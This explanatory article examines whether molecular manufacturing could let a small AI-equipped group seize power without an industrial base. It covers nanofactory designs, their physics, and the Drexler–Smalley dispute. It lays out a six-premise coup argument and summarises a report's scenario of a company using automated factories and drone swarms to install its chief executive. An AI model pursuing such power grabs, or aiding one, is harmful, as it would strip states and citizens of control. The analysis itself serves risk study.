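# Molecular manufacturing and the claim that a small group could seize power without an industrial base

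## What molecular manufacturing is and which argument it answers

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things, including more manufacturing machines, by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. It does not exist yet. Its best-known advocate, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, popularised the idea in the 1980s. He has described factories small enough to sit on a desk that would turn simple chemicals and electricity into most of what modern industry makes. The idea is now part of a debate about whether a handful of people with very capable AI systems could take control of a country. Molecular manufacturing would remove one of the main reasons for thinking they could not, which is that they would need an industrial base.

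### The industrial-base argument

An AI system might design an excellent drone and plan a campaign around it, but someone still has to make thousands of the drones, which takes ore, electricity, factories, suppliers, workers and time. Most of this activity is hard to hide, and all of it depends on people who can refuse, ask questions or call the police.

People who worry a lot about AI and coups accept that this describes the present. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, says that building a serious military force today is slow, takes many people and is hard to hide. A government would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one. The report adds that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce, and that this need spreads power through society.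 Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, goes further. He says in a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode that even capable AI systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world.

A country's industrial base consists of the mines, energy supply, factories, supply chains and workers it needs to produce weapons and other goods at scale. Mines and wells provide raw materials, and power stations provide the energy to process them. Factories turn the materials into parts and machines. Supply chains bring together components that no single plant could make alone, and workers operate, repair and supervise all of it.

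Building an industrial base takes time because its parts depend on one another. Binder (2026) points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics, and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Nobody can build the factory before these inputs exist. Binder used government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work for free. According to Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, such an economy would double about once a year. The time an economy, or a population of machines or organisms, takes to double is usually called its doubling time.

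A doubling every year would be extremely fast by historical standards but slow for a conspirator. Robots alone would also only partly meet the sceptic's objection. They would replace the workers, who are the people most likely to refuse an order or tell a newspaper, but the mines, steelworks and power stations would remain in plain view. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which the industrial base remains but comes under one person's control. A company automates away its own staff, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge stock of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government then tries to break it up, the company makes a swarm of small drones that puts its chief executive in power.

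Molecular manufacturing is the proposed way to do without an industrial base. It comes up in the related debate about hostile AI for the same reason. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post on how AI might disempower humanity, describes newcomers to the subject as fixated on the idea that computers cannot hurt anyone because they have no arms or legs. It mentions nanotechnology as one of the standard replies, with the word "magical" in quotation marks beside it.

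### What the term covers

"Nanotechnology" covers more than these writers mean. The official American definition is the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or a few atoms across. The definition includes stain-resistant coatings and computer chips. Chipmakers deposit and etch material in very fine patterns, but they do not choose where each atom goes within them.

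Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is any way of making things to a design that specifies the position of each atom. Molecular manufacturing is its most ambitious form, in which machines place reactive molecules at chosen positions to build large objects, including more such machines. Usage is loose, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short review for the charity evaluator's readers, treats the two terms as rough synonyms. It excludes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and microscopes that can move single atoms, because none of these lets anyone program the manufacture of an object large enough to see and handle.

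Ordinary chemistry is already precise in one sense, since every molecule of aspirin has the same atoms in the same places. Chemists mix ingredients in a liquid, where the molecules drift about and react when they happen to meet in the right way, so nobody has to position individual atoms. This works very well for small molecules, but it offers no obvious way to build a gearbox from billions of atoms in an arrangement that the ingredients would never form by themselves.

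The proposed alternative is mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position, so that a machine controls which molecules meet instead of leaving it to chance. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that physical force would also supply any energy the reaction needed, which matters most for reactions that would not proceed on their own.

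### From Feynman to the nanofactory

Histories of the subject usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959, which the institute's magazine printed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Feynman calculated that, at about a hundred atoms for each bit of information, all the books in the world would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. Living cells already stored information on that scale, moved about and manufactured substances, so Feynman suggested that people might learn to build tiny working objects too. He was open that the talk was about what the laws of physics permit, and he set aside the question of how anyone would do it. In the talk's most famous line, Feynman asked what would follow if people learned to place single atoms wherever they liked. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler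 co-founded, quotes that line in its own account of the field.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gave general readers an answer to that question. It starts from the idea that things differ because their atoms are arranged differently. Atoms arranged one way make up soil, air and water, and "arranged another, they make up ripe strawberries" (quoted from the later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, 2023). Drexler proposed a nanometre-scale device, the molecular assembler, that would build structures by mechanosynthesis, adding a few atoms at a time to the surface of a workpiece. It could also build copies of itself. Drexler promised that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Critics took this as a claim that assemblers could build anything, though Drexler also warned in the same book that they "will not be able to build everything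 that could exist".

*Nanosystems* (1992) was the technical sequel, and Drexler told GiveWell that he held it to a more conservative standard of proof. Its figures include positioning of molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, more than a million operations per second for each device, and production of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). Advocates now defend a design called the nanofactory, a fixed unit containing a very large number of small machines. None of these machines could replicate alone, but the factory as a whole could make another factory. The change of design also moved the discussion away from "grey goo", the scenario in which loose microscopic replicators consume the planet. Drexler holds that grey goo could happen only if somebody designed it deliberately. The argument about small groups does not depend on that scenario.

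### What a nanofactory would replace

The Nanofactory Collaboration is a loose network of researchers who have been trying to design a nanofactory since 2000. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine whose feedstock, the simple molecules it builds with, would be natural gas, propane or acetylene, with small amounts of other compounds to supply elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. The product would be diamondoid, a family of stiff, diamond-like solids made mostly of carbon. The proposal compares with the industrial base as follows.

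| Function | An industrial base today | A nanofactory, if it worked as described |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Mines, wells and refineries supply many metals, minerals and fuels | Uses a few common chemicals |
| Energy | Power stations and grids supply it | Still needs electricity, and cooling as well |
| Parts and machines | Specialised plants make them with other machines | Builds them up from molecules, and builds more nanofactories |
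| Supply chains | Many firms make and ship components | Makes and joins the components inside one unit |
| Labour | Workers operate, assemble and repair | Follows a data file; AI could do the design and supervision |
| Growth | Takes about a year to double, even with free labour | Doubles in under three hours, on the figure in *Nanosystems* |

The saving in raw materials comes from using carbon in place of many other materials. An ordinary drone has copper in its motors and lithium in its battery, and each metal has its own mines and refineries. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects most diamondoid machinery to be made mainly of carbon and to need only a dozen elements, nearly all of them common. A nanofactory could not turn one element into another, so anyone who wanted uranium would still have to obtain it. However, GiveWell guesses that centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among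 the more worrying things such a factory could make, along with new types of drone.

Energy is the function that a nanofactory would replace least. Like any factory, it would need a power supply and a way to get rid of its heat. Advocates reply that it could make the equipment for this itself, and the Nanofactory Collaboration lists devices for cheap energy production among the expected products.

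Molecular manufacturing would shrink both the supply chain and the workforce needed to make weapons. Drexler described to GiveWell a machine that reads a data file, as a 3D printer does, and could make everything modern industry makes and more. Because it would make each part on the spot, an engineer could design, build, test and change a weapon without waiting for a supplier or giving one a chance to question what the parts were for. This answers the political half of the sceptic's case, which is that arms production today involves thousands of people who might object, since a nanofactory would need someone to own it and something to write the files.

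The speed of growth makes the largest difference. A group that starts with one kilogram of nanofactory and wants a thousand tonnes needs a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings (2^20 is roughly 1,050,000). At one doubling a year, this takes twenty years. At one doubling every 10,000 seconds, it takes 200,000 seconds, a little over two days, provided that feedstock, power and cooling keep pace. A government would then have days to notice the growth instead of decades.

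### The argument in six premises

GiveWell wrote in 2015 that, if the technology worked, people could develop new weapons more easily and produce them cheaply, quickly and at scale from "an extremely small manufacturing base". It was thinking of terrorists when it raised the possibility that an individual or small group might do this. The newer version of the argument concerns people who have very capable AI and want to rule, and it depends on six premises.

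1. **Machines can control the chemistry.** A device can bring reactive molecules together at a chosen spot and get the intended bond, almost every time, over a very long run of operations.
2. **Someone can build the machines.** Mechanosynthesis can go beyond single reactions to a complete factory, and there is a way to reach the first such factory with tools that already exist.
3. **The machines can multiply fast within physical limits.** Energy, waste heat and raw materials do not stretch the doubling time from hours to years.
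4. **AI can develop them soon.** AI systems can do most of the research without decades of experiments or a large and visible research establishment, which would be an industrial base of another kind.
5. **One small group can have them first.** It reaches a working nanofactory before rivals do, and before a government finds out and steps in.
6. **The group can turn the output into power.** Weapons and machines in quantity give it lasting control over a state and the people who live there.

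The conclusion depends on all six premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together a chance of about 26 per cent. The premises also belong to different fields. A chemist who knows a lot about the first may have nothing useful to say about the last, and the reverse may be true of a scholar of coups.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "soon" in its fourth premise. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast physical production might grow after AI can do human work, puts nanotechnology third in a sequence. AI systems first direct human labourers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and finally very small machines arrive, although the note allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology earlier. If this order held, whoever got the first nanofactory would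 probably live in a world already full of automated industry. Molecular manufacturing would then make an existing industrial base faster, and a small group without one would have no special advantage. The argument therefore depends on the nanofactory arriving before the robot economy or in place of it.

Some forecasts predict that molecular manufacturing will arrive very early. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally startling, within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds it plausible that AI systems will improve that quickly, but objects that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies themselves are to develop. Its essay notes that a nuclear weapon is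 probably much harder to make than an axe, no matter who makes it.

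## How an assembler and a nanofactory are supposed to work

Advocates of molecular manufacturing have moved from Drexler's free-moving assembler to the fixed nanofactory. This section still describes the assembler first, because its arithmetic is simple and also applies to the factory.

### The assembler of 1986

In the description reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader moves along a tape, a long molecule with bumps that encode instructions like the holes in punched paper. The bumps trigger the arm to move or change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in fuel for the motors and building material. The arm presses this material onto an unfinished structure, where it bonds on contact. A device that copied itself would also need extra arms to hold the work, machinery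 to process chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that all this would take fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin.

The time a machine needs to copy itself is the number of operations in the job divided by the number it can do each second:

t = N / f

Drexler assumed that each operation would place one atom and that the arm would perform a million operations a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes process molecules. At that rate, the billion operations needed to make a copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium needs to copy itself under good conditions. Since every copy would start making copies too, one assembler in a bottle of chemicals would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than a day they would weigh a ton.

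The result depends on the assumed speed. At one operation every ten minutes, the same billion operations take about 19,000 years. The microscopes that move single atoms today work much closer to this speed than to the fast one. Mark Friedenbach, in a note on Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), attributes their slowness to the large piezoelectric parts that move the probe, and argues that a nanometre-scale arm would not have this problem.

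### Why Drexler moved to a factory

A single assembler cannot make anything large enough to use. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003), a device that places a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram of product. Making useful objects therefore requires an enormous number of devices. Because these work together, there is little point in giving each one its own computer, tape and full set of tools.

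Chris Phoenix and Drexler published this case in "Safe exponential manufacturing" in 2004. According to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper argues that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating parts. He also had a political reason for making this point. He thought fear of runaway replicators had made rational debate harder and drawn attention away from strategic competition and the research.

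An assembler Ralph Merkle designed in 1999 shows where the inefficiency comes from. It would float in a liquid and receive instructions as pressure pulses through it. This limited it to 10 million pulses a second, although Merkle calculated that the internal mechanism could run ten times faster. Its parts would move forward on ratchets, with springs strong enough to resist random vibration from heat, and each click would waste the energy stored in a spring. Phoenix replaces the pulses with a direct mechanical link to a computer and the ratchets with sliding pins, which hold each part in place and let the machine recover most of the energy.

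A nanofactory keeps the exponential growth that made the assembler so alarming, but it sits in one place, with a power cable and a cooling supply. Somebody can therefore own, guard or confiscate it, which matters to anyone planning or trying to prevent a coup.

### From feedstock to finished object

The process starts with a liquid containing small organic molecules and impurities. In the *Nanosystems* design, a mechanism sorts the molecules and orients them the same way as they enter. It uses receptors, which are hollows that fit the wanted molecule and hold others poorly. Each receptor picks up a molecule on one side of a wall and releases it on the other, and a series of receptors makes the supply purer at each step. Phoenix expects this to reduce the need for expensive, highly purified chemicals. The space inside the wall is a vacuum or contains a thin inert gas, so the building material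 touches only the parts meant for it.

Next, the machine attaches the molecule to a tool. Drexler compares the tool to a single-shot stapler, with a handle that the machine can grip and a few atoms loaded at the other end. The tool presses those atoms against a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a bond forms. The workpiece must hold the atoms more strongly than the tool does, so that they stay behind when the tool pulls away. The empty tool then goes back for another load.

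Drexler proposes two kinds of machine. A molecular mill carries tools and workpieces past each other on belts and rollers, and each station performs one reaction repeatedly. It is fast and wastes little energy, but it can make only the parts its stations suit. Phoenix points out that nobody has worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all of its own parts. A molecular manipulator is a programmable arm, slower than a mill but much more flexible. The arm in *Nanosystems* is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* it has 49 parts, not counting the base. In Drexler's factory, mills make standard blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and arms put the blocks together. Phoenix's factory has no mills and consists mainly of programmable machines he calls fabricators, each of which builds a block 200 nanometres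 wide from about 1.4 billion atoms.

Drexler calls the process of building large objects from small blocks convergent assembly. Small machines join blocks and pass the result to larger machines, which do the same. In his example, robots assemble a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assemble each of those from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Only ten levels would separate the car from its molecules. Drexler's factory design also has ten stages, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Phoenix's design joins eight blocks at a time into one that is twice as wide. Repeating this 19 times turns 200-nanometre blocks into a cube 10.5 centimetres wide.

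The blocks also have to stay together. In theory, two bare diamond surfaces should bond seamlessly on contact, but Phoenix notes that a 1997 simulation by Sinnott and colleagues produced bonds without a seamless joint. Phoenix therefore uses a mechanical fastening, in which tiny ridges covering each block's faces spread and interlock as the faces come together. Phoenix calculates that the smallest practical ridges would give a joint about 47 per cent as strong as solid diamond.

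All of this produces heat. Phoenix allows 10^-17 joules for each atom placed, which covers friction, the chemistry and the computing with a good deal to spare. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so each kilogram of product takes about 140 kilowatt-hours. At four kilograms every three hours, the factory gives off nearly 200 kilowatts, roughly the output of a powerful car engine, from a box of about half a cubic metre. Phoenix uses a coolant proposed by Drexler, a fluid full of tiny capsules of ice that absorb heat as they melt. Just under two litres of it would have to flow through the factory every second, through channels measuring 1 by 16 micrometres. One such factory could run on the electricity supply of a large building, but thousands of them would need hundreds of megawatts.

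### The claimed performance

The figures below are calculations. Nobody has measured any of them on a working machine.

| | Factory in *Nanosystems* (1992) | Phoenix's nanofactory (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | About 1 kg | Just under 10 kg, without coolant |
| Output | About 1 kg an hour | About 4 kg in three hours |
| Speed of each device | More than a million operations a second | About 130,000 atoms a second |
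| Power and heat | Cooling for about 100 kW in a cubic centimetre | About 200 kW in half a cubic metre |
| Errors | One in 10^15 operations, for a mature arm | Fewer than one in 25 million, probably about one in a billion |
| Time to copy itself | About an hour | Nine to fifteen hours |

The error rate in Phoenix's column is the one he thinks a fabricator would need to work at all, whereas Drexler calculated his from a design for an arm. The range in the last row comes from different parts of Phoenix's paper, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives twelve hours for the same design. A factory takes several production runs to copy itself because it weighs more than twice what it can make in one run.

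Phoenix bases the three-hour run on Merkle's estimate that an assembler would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms, and assumes that the same mechanism could work about ten times faster inside a factory. He calls the result "plausible, though not defensible". An error of a few times would make little difference to a small group. At fifteen hours per doubling, the twenty doublings from one kilogram to a thousand tonnes take twelve and a half days. They take twenty hours at the one hour claimed for Drexler's factory, and a little over two days at Drexler's looser limit of 10,000 seconds.

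The fabricator is a much larger uncertainty. Phoenix assumes one exists and describes how to get from it to a factory through a chain of about 60 devices, each around twice the size of the one before. This would take roughly 40 days if every design worked the first time. He writes that nobody has a complete design for the fabricator, or even a complete set of figures for one. The 40-day estimate excludes the time needed to develop the first fabricator and to find and fix mistakes afterwards.

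### Why small machines should be fast

The idea that a tiny robot arm could perform a million operations a second is worth taking seriously because small things vibrate faster than large things of the same shape. For example, a short ruler held over the edge of a table buzzes faster than a long one.

The frequency at which an object naturally vibrates is proportional to √(k/m), where k is its stiffness and m its mass. *What can we learn from scaling*, a text from a nanoelectronics group in Basel, derives what happens to each as the length L changes. One can think of a rod as a bundle of small springs. A rod half as long has half as many springs end to end, which makes it stiffer, but it is also half as thick each way and so has only a quarter as many side by side. Overall it is half as stiff. Its mass falls to an eighth. The ratio k/m is then four times as large, and the frequency doubles.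 In general:

k ∝ L, m ∝ L³, so frequency ∝ 1/L

The assembler arm Drexler describes would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it should be able to move back and forth about fifty million times as often. Its tip would travel at an ordinary speed but have very little distance to cover. A million movements a second for this arm would be like one movement a minute for a person.

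This is a good argument about mechanics, and it explains why few critics object to the arm's speed itself. It does not show how often the machine can complete a useful operation, because the arm also has to collect a loaded tool, the bond has to form in the time allowed, and the machine has to get rid of the heat.

### Why the machines have to be stiff

Heat makes everything jiggle, and at this scale the jiggling is large enough to matter. An arm that is supposed to hold a molecule above one atom will wander about that position, and if it wanders far enough the molecule may bond to the atom next door. Drexler devotes a whole chapter of *Nanosystems* to the problem. The basic formula for the variance of the tip's position in any one direction is:

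σ² = k_B T / k_s

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy; T is the absolute temperature; and k_s is how stiffly the arm holds its tip. The square root, σ, is the typical distance between where the tip is and where it should be.

For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature (300 kelvin), k_B T is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules and σ² is 4.1 × 10^-22 square metres, so the typical wobble, σ, is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the wobble is less than a seventh of the distance from the target atom to its neighbour.

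Rare, large wobbles cause the errors, and they become much less likely as the arm gets stiffer. If the displacements follow a bell curve, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has well under a one-in-a-trillion chance of being at least 0.15 nanometres out of position at a given moment. At 1 newton per metre, the chance is about 2 per cent. The estimate is crude because real errors also depend on the shapes of the molecules and what else they could react with, but it shows why the designers care so much about stiffness.

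It also shows that small size makes the design harder. A half-size arm of the same shape is half as stiff, so its tip wobbles more, while the atoms it has to target stay the same size. Drexler therefore designed the arms to be short and thick and chose diamondoid, because few other materials are stiff enough. A protein would be much too floppy to do the same job in the same way.

A low error rate matters because each job takes so many operations. If each operation fails with probability p, the chance of completing N operations without a mistake is (1 − p)^N. For a billion-atom block and an error rate of one in a billion, that chance is about 37 per cent. At one error in a hundred million, only about one block in 22,000 would be perfect. At Drexler's rate of one in 10^15, nearly all of them would be. *Nanosystems* also describes a simpler machine, a minimal assembler of about 20 million atoms,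 which according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* could tolerate a higher error rate of one in a hundred million. At one operation per atom, about four copies in five would then be perfect.

Even perfect chemistry would leave some faults, because natural background radiation breaks bonds. Phoenix estimates that radiation would spoil about one fabricator in ten million during a production run, or about ten billion in a factory this size. He therefore adds 4,930 spares to every group of 8,192 working fabricators. A computer in each group shuts down the faulty machines and uses the spares instead.

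### Jones's objections and the replies

The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the tools' "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to do the chemistry. Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote the book *Soft Machines*, has focused more on the machinery. In *The future of nanotechnology*, he accepts that a radical form of nanotechnology could still bring great benefits. But he objects that Drexler borrowed from the wrong branch of engineering. The Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* summarises the point by saying that very different physics governs molecular machines in water and large machine tools made of hard metal. The molecular machines in living cells are made of soft molecules that assemble themselves and get useful work out of random motion, as Jones explained in a conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded in 2014. A nanofactory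 has to suppress that motion. Jones listed his more specific worries on his blog in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

One worry is that the parts would not keep their shape. Atoms at the surface of a crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside, which leaves them with spare bonds, and they often shift and pair up with one another. A gear made of a few thousand atoms is largely surface, and many published designs also bend their bonds far from the usual angles, so the atoms might rearrange and ruin the gear's shape. The usual reply is to cap the spare bonds with hydrogen, as Phoenix does on the faces of his blocks. A contributor to *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the material does not turn itself into graphite. This is a fair answer for finished parts but a weaker one for tools and half-built parts, which need some bare, reactive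 atoms so that other atoms can bond to them.

Jones also doubts whether even diamond is stiff enough for complicated machinery with closely fitting parts. The same LessWrong contributor replies that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. That is true, but a microscope holds its tip with a solid instrument many centimetres across, while an arm 100 nanometres long has to supply all of its own stiffness. Rintamaki thinks that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with positional uncertainty. Its formula is not in dispute, but the stiffness of a real arm, with dozens of parts and joints that all flex slightly, is uncertain.

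Friction is harder to assess. Phoenix's factory contains about 12,700 square metres of internal wall, and a huge number of parts slide against one another between the walls. Even slight friction could heat them, and hot surfaces are more likely to rearrange. Drexler and Merkle have calculated that some pairs of atomically smooth surfaces should slide with no static friction and very little drag. Phoenix relies on these calculations, but warns that friction can vary by orders of magnitude with the details of a surface, and that nobody can estimate it reliably for a fabricator without a detailed design.

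Higher friction than expected might slow a nanofactory down without making it impossible. Phoenix notes that the power lost to drag in a gas rises with the square of the speed. If sliding friction behaved the same way, a factory with ten times the expected friction could stay at the same temperature by running about three times slower. But a part that snaps suddenly from one position to another loses energy at every snap, however slowly the machine runs, so running slower would reduce this heat only in proportion to output.

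The remaining worry is contamination, because bare reactive surfaces would bond to almost any stray molecule, such as oxygen or water, and the factory has to take in new material all the time. Advocates rely on the receptors to keep unwanted molecules out. But by Phoenix's own account, a single faulty atom in the 25-million-atom graphite casing of Merkle's assembler could let in contaminants that would ruin the work in progress. A factory could isolate a damaged section, but it would also have much more wall to keep intact.

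Advocates do not claim to have solved all this. Jones repeated several of his points in a magazine article in 2008, and Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that these were "research challenges, not showstoppers", and had been familiar for years. That description seems about right. Jones has not shown that a nanofactory would break a law of physics, though the replies do not show that anyone could make one work. His objections count most against a short timetable, since someone would have to solve each problem with real materials.

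### What exists only in calculation

The chemistry has had the most careful theoretical treatment. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that could, in theory, build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. The researchers used quantum-chemical calculations to check each reaction and the plausible ways it might go wrong. The calculations cover reactions at the tip of a tool, but not whether a complete machine could deliver the tool to the right place a billion times.

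Less is known about the machinery. Phoenix cites a 1998 study in which Cagin and colleagues simulated gears and a neon pump that Drexler and Merkle had designed. He notes that nobody has designed a nanometre-scale clutch in detail, although Drexler's robot arm would need clutches or something like them. There is little to simulate above the level of single parts. Phoenix's figures for the factory come from a short computer program that adds up volumes, wall areas, failure rates and coolant pressures, and they all depend on the assumed fabricator.

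The US National Academy of Sciences considered this kind of evidence in a 2006 review requested by Congress. According to GiveWell, the committee did not identify specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but it declined to rely on them because it thought nobody could yet predict the speeds, error rates and efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Rintamaki starts from a more sympathetic position but reaches a similar view, that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would not be as fast or as strong as the book suggests.

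Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to a nanofactory: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure made by mechanosynthesis, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. By his account in 2024, experimenters had achieved mechanosynthesis many times and taken some steps towards a three-dimensional structure, but nobody had built a motor this way.

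## The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, made the best-known argument that machines cannot control chemistry, which would make a nanofactory impossible. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and was a leading supporter of a national American research programme in nanotechnology. He and Drexler argued in print from 2001 to 2003. Smalley's main objections were wrong as he stated them, but he also asked which reactions a nanofactory would use, and Drexler did not give much of an answer in his replies.

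### What Smalley thought in 1997

Smalley was at first something of an admirer. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had prompted his own work in nanotechnology. In 1997 he was the keynote speaker at a conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute, where he gave the interview in Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

Smalley already had names for two problems. A robot that picked up atoms would have "fat fingers", too big for the work, and "sticky fingers", which could not let go. He estimated that 10 or 20 atoms take a critical part in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, so a machine might have to control 60 separate motions. But he suggested putting a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger, "and then I think you can do it". (A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, and enzymes are the catalysts in living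 cells.) So four years before he declared the assembler impossible, Smalley thought that something like it might work.

In between, nanotechnology had acquired a frightening reputation. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of new technologies, including self-replicating machines. The same year Smalley wrote a passage for a US government report, which the Foresight Institute excerpted in *richard smalley derides concept of nanobots*. He hoped nanotechnology would draw young Americans into science as nothing had since Sputnik, and he wrote that the main fear standing in the way was of the self-replicating "nanobot".

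### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case to the public in September 2001 in the Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subtitle, Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. Finney (2001) posted the central passages to a mailing list, and their fat-fingers argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The bonds an atom forms depend on the exact positions of all the atoms around it, so a machine that places one atom has to control its neighbours as well.
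2. Each of those atoms needs a manipulator, or finger, of its own.
3. Fingers consist of atoms too, so they cannot shrink below a certain size.
4. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, which cannot hold all the fingers.
5. Therefore no machine can have complete control of the chemistry.

Premises three and four are plainly true. Drexler and his colleagues disputed the second. In 2001 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted a rebuttal by him and seven others. Two of them, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, answered both objections at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They point out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single finger brings up the other. The other atoms need no fingers because their existing bonds hold them in place. Ho and Lee had already carried out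 a reaction this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument that images and moves single atoms using the electric current between a sharp probe and a surface.

Freitas and Merkle also offer a fallback in case single atoms or very small molecules prove too awkward to handle. Ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and machines could then assemble them. They compare this with the ribosome, the molecular machine in every living cell that builds proteins by joining ready-made amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies. A product is atomically precise if its atoms are in the right places, however they got there, so the protein qualifies even though nothing gripped its atoms one by one.

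In his sticky-fingers argument, Smalley reasoned that the atoms of the finger would bond to the atom it was carrying, so that "it will often be impossible" to release the atom in the right spot. This depends on an unstated premise, that the finger usually holds the atom at least as firmly as the workpiece does. Drexler's side denies this, because a designer can choose the tool. In Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Merkle describes a reaction that he and a colleague had studied with quantum-chemical calculations. A tool holding a reactive carbon atom by a double bond moves it to a diamond surface, where the atom bonds to a pair of carbon atoms. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which weakens its hold by breaking one half of the double bond. When the tool pulls away, the other half breaks and the carbon atom stays on the diamond.

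Smalley's conclusion also does not follow from his premise. He wrote that release would "often" be impossible, then concluded that mechanical nanobots were not possible at all. Freitas and Merkle reply that some unworkable reactions do not rule out a great number of workable ones. Their favourite counterexample is again the ribosome, which builds precise structures and has neither problem.

The ribosome refutes the claim that the two problems are universal, but it is weaker evidence for a nanofactory because it works in water, with flexible molecules, and makes only one family of products. In a later comment on the debate, Jones likewise argues that cells are compelling evidence that some radical nanotechnology is possible, but do not show that Drexler's version would work.

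### The open letters

Drexler wrote an open letter to Smalley on 16 April 2003, accusing him of attacking a straw man. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would neither have nor need "Smalley fingers". His proposal had always been to position reactive molecules mechanically, and he denied that it involved manipulating individual atoms.

Drexler was right that his technical work contains no device with a finger for every atom, but Smalley had some excuse for the mistake. *Engines of Creation* describes assemblers adding a few atoms at a time to a workpiece, and many of the proposed reactions end with a tool transferring a single atom. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single molecules with scanning probes, later called Drexler's wording imprecise and misleading for this reason. In comments on Jones's blog, he suggested that Drexler had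 meant to deny only that a computer would position loose atoms one at a time.

Smalley promised to answer within a few weeks. After more than two months without an answer, Drexler (2003) compared three of Smalley's statements in *Toward closure*. In 1999 Smalley had told the US Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers. In March 2003 he told a presidential advisory council that the ultimate nanotechnology would build one atom at a time. Drexler asked whether Smalley was retracting his 2001 claim.

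Smalley's quoted remarks probably don't contradict his objection, since a chemist can expect people to make large, atomically perfect objects some day and still think a robot arm is a hopeless way to do it. But the quotations show how loosely Smalley used the phrase, and Drexler's letter states the disputed goal better than anything before it. The goal is to control where each atom ends up in the product, as chemists and cells already do, without having to grab all the neighbouring atoms.

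### Enzymes and water

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the full exchange on 1 December 2003 under the title *Nanotechnology*. Baum (2003) introduced the four letters, which began with Drexler's from April.

Smalley began his reply with an apology, then said that Drexler apparently agreed that fingers placing single atoms would never work. He extended the objection to molecules, arguing that a larger building block has more atoms that might go astray and so would need even more fingers. Here Smalley repeated a premise that Drexler had denied, and he gave no new reason for it.

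Smalley then turned to a new argument. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, and Smalley took the comparison literally. He agreed that a device using enzymes could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and whether there was a living cell inside the nanobot. He also asked how the nanobot would choose the right enzyme, hold it correctly and detect when it was damaged.

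1. Only a tool very much like an enzyme can control a reaction precisely enough.
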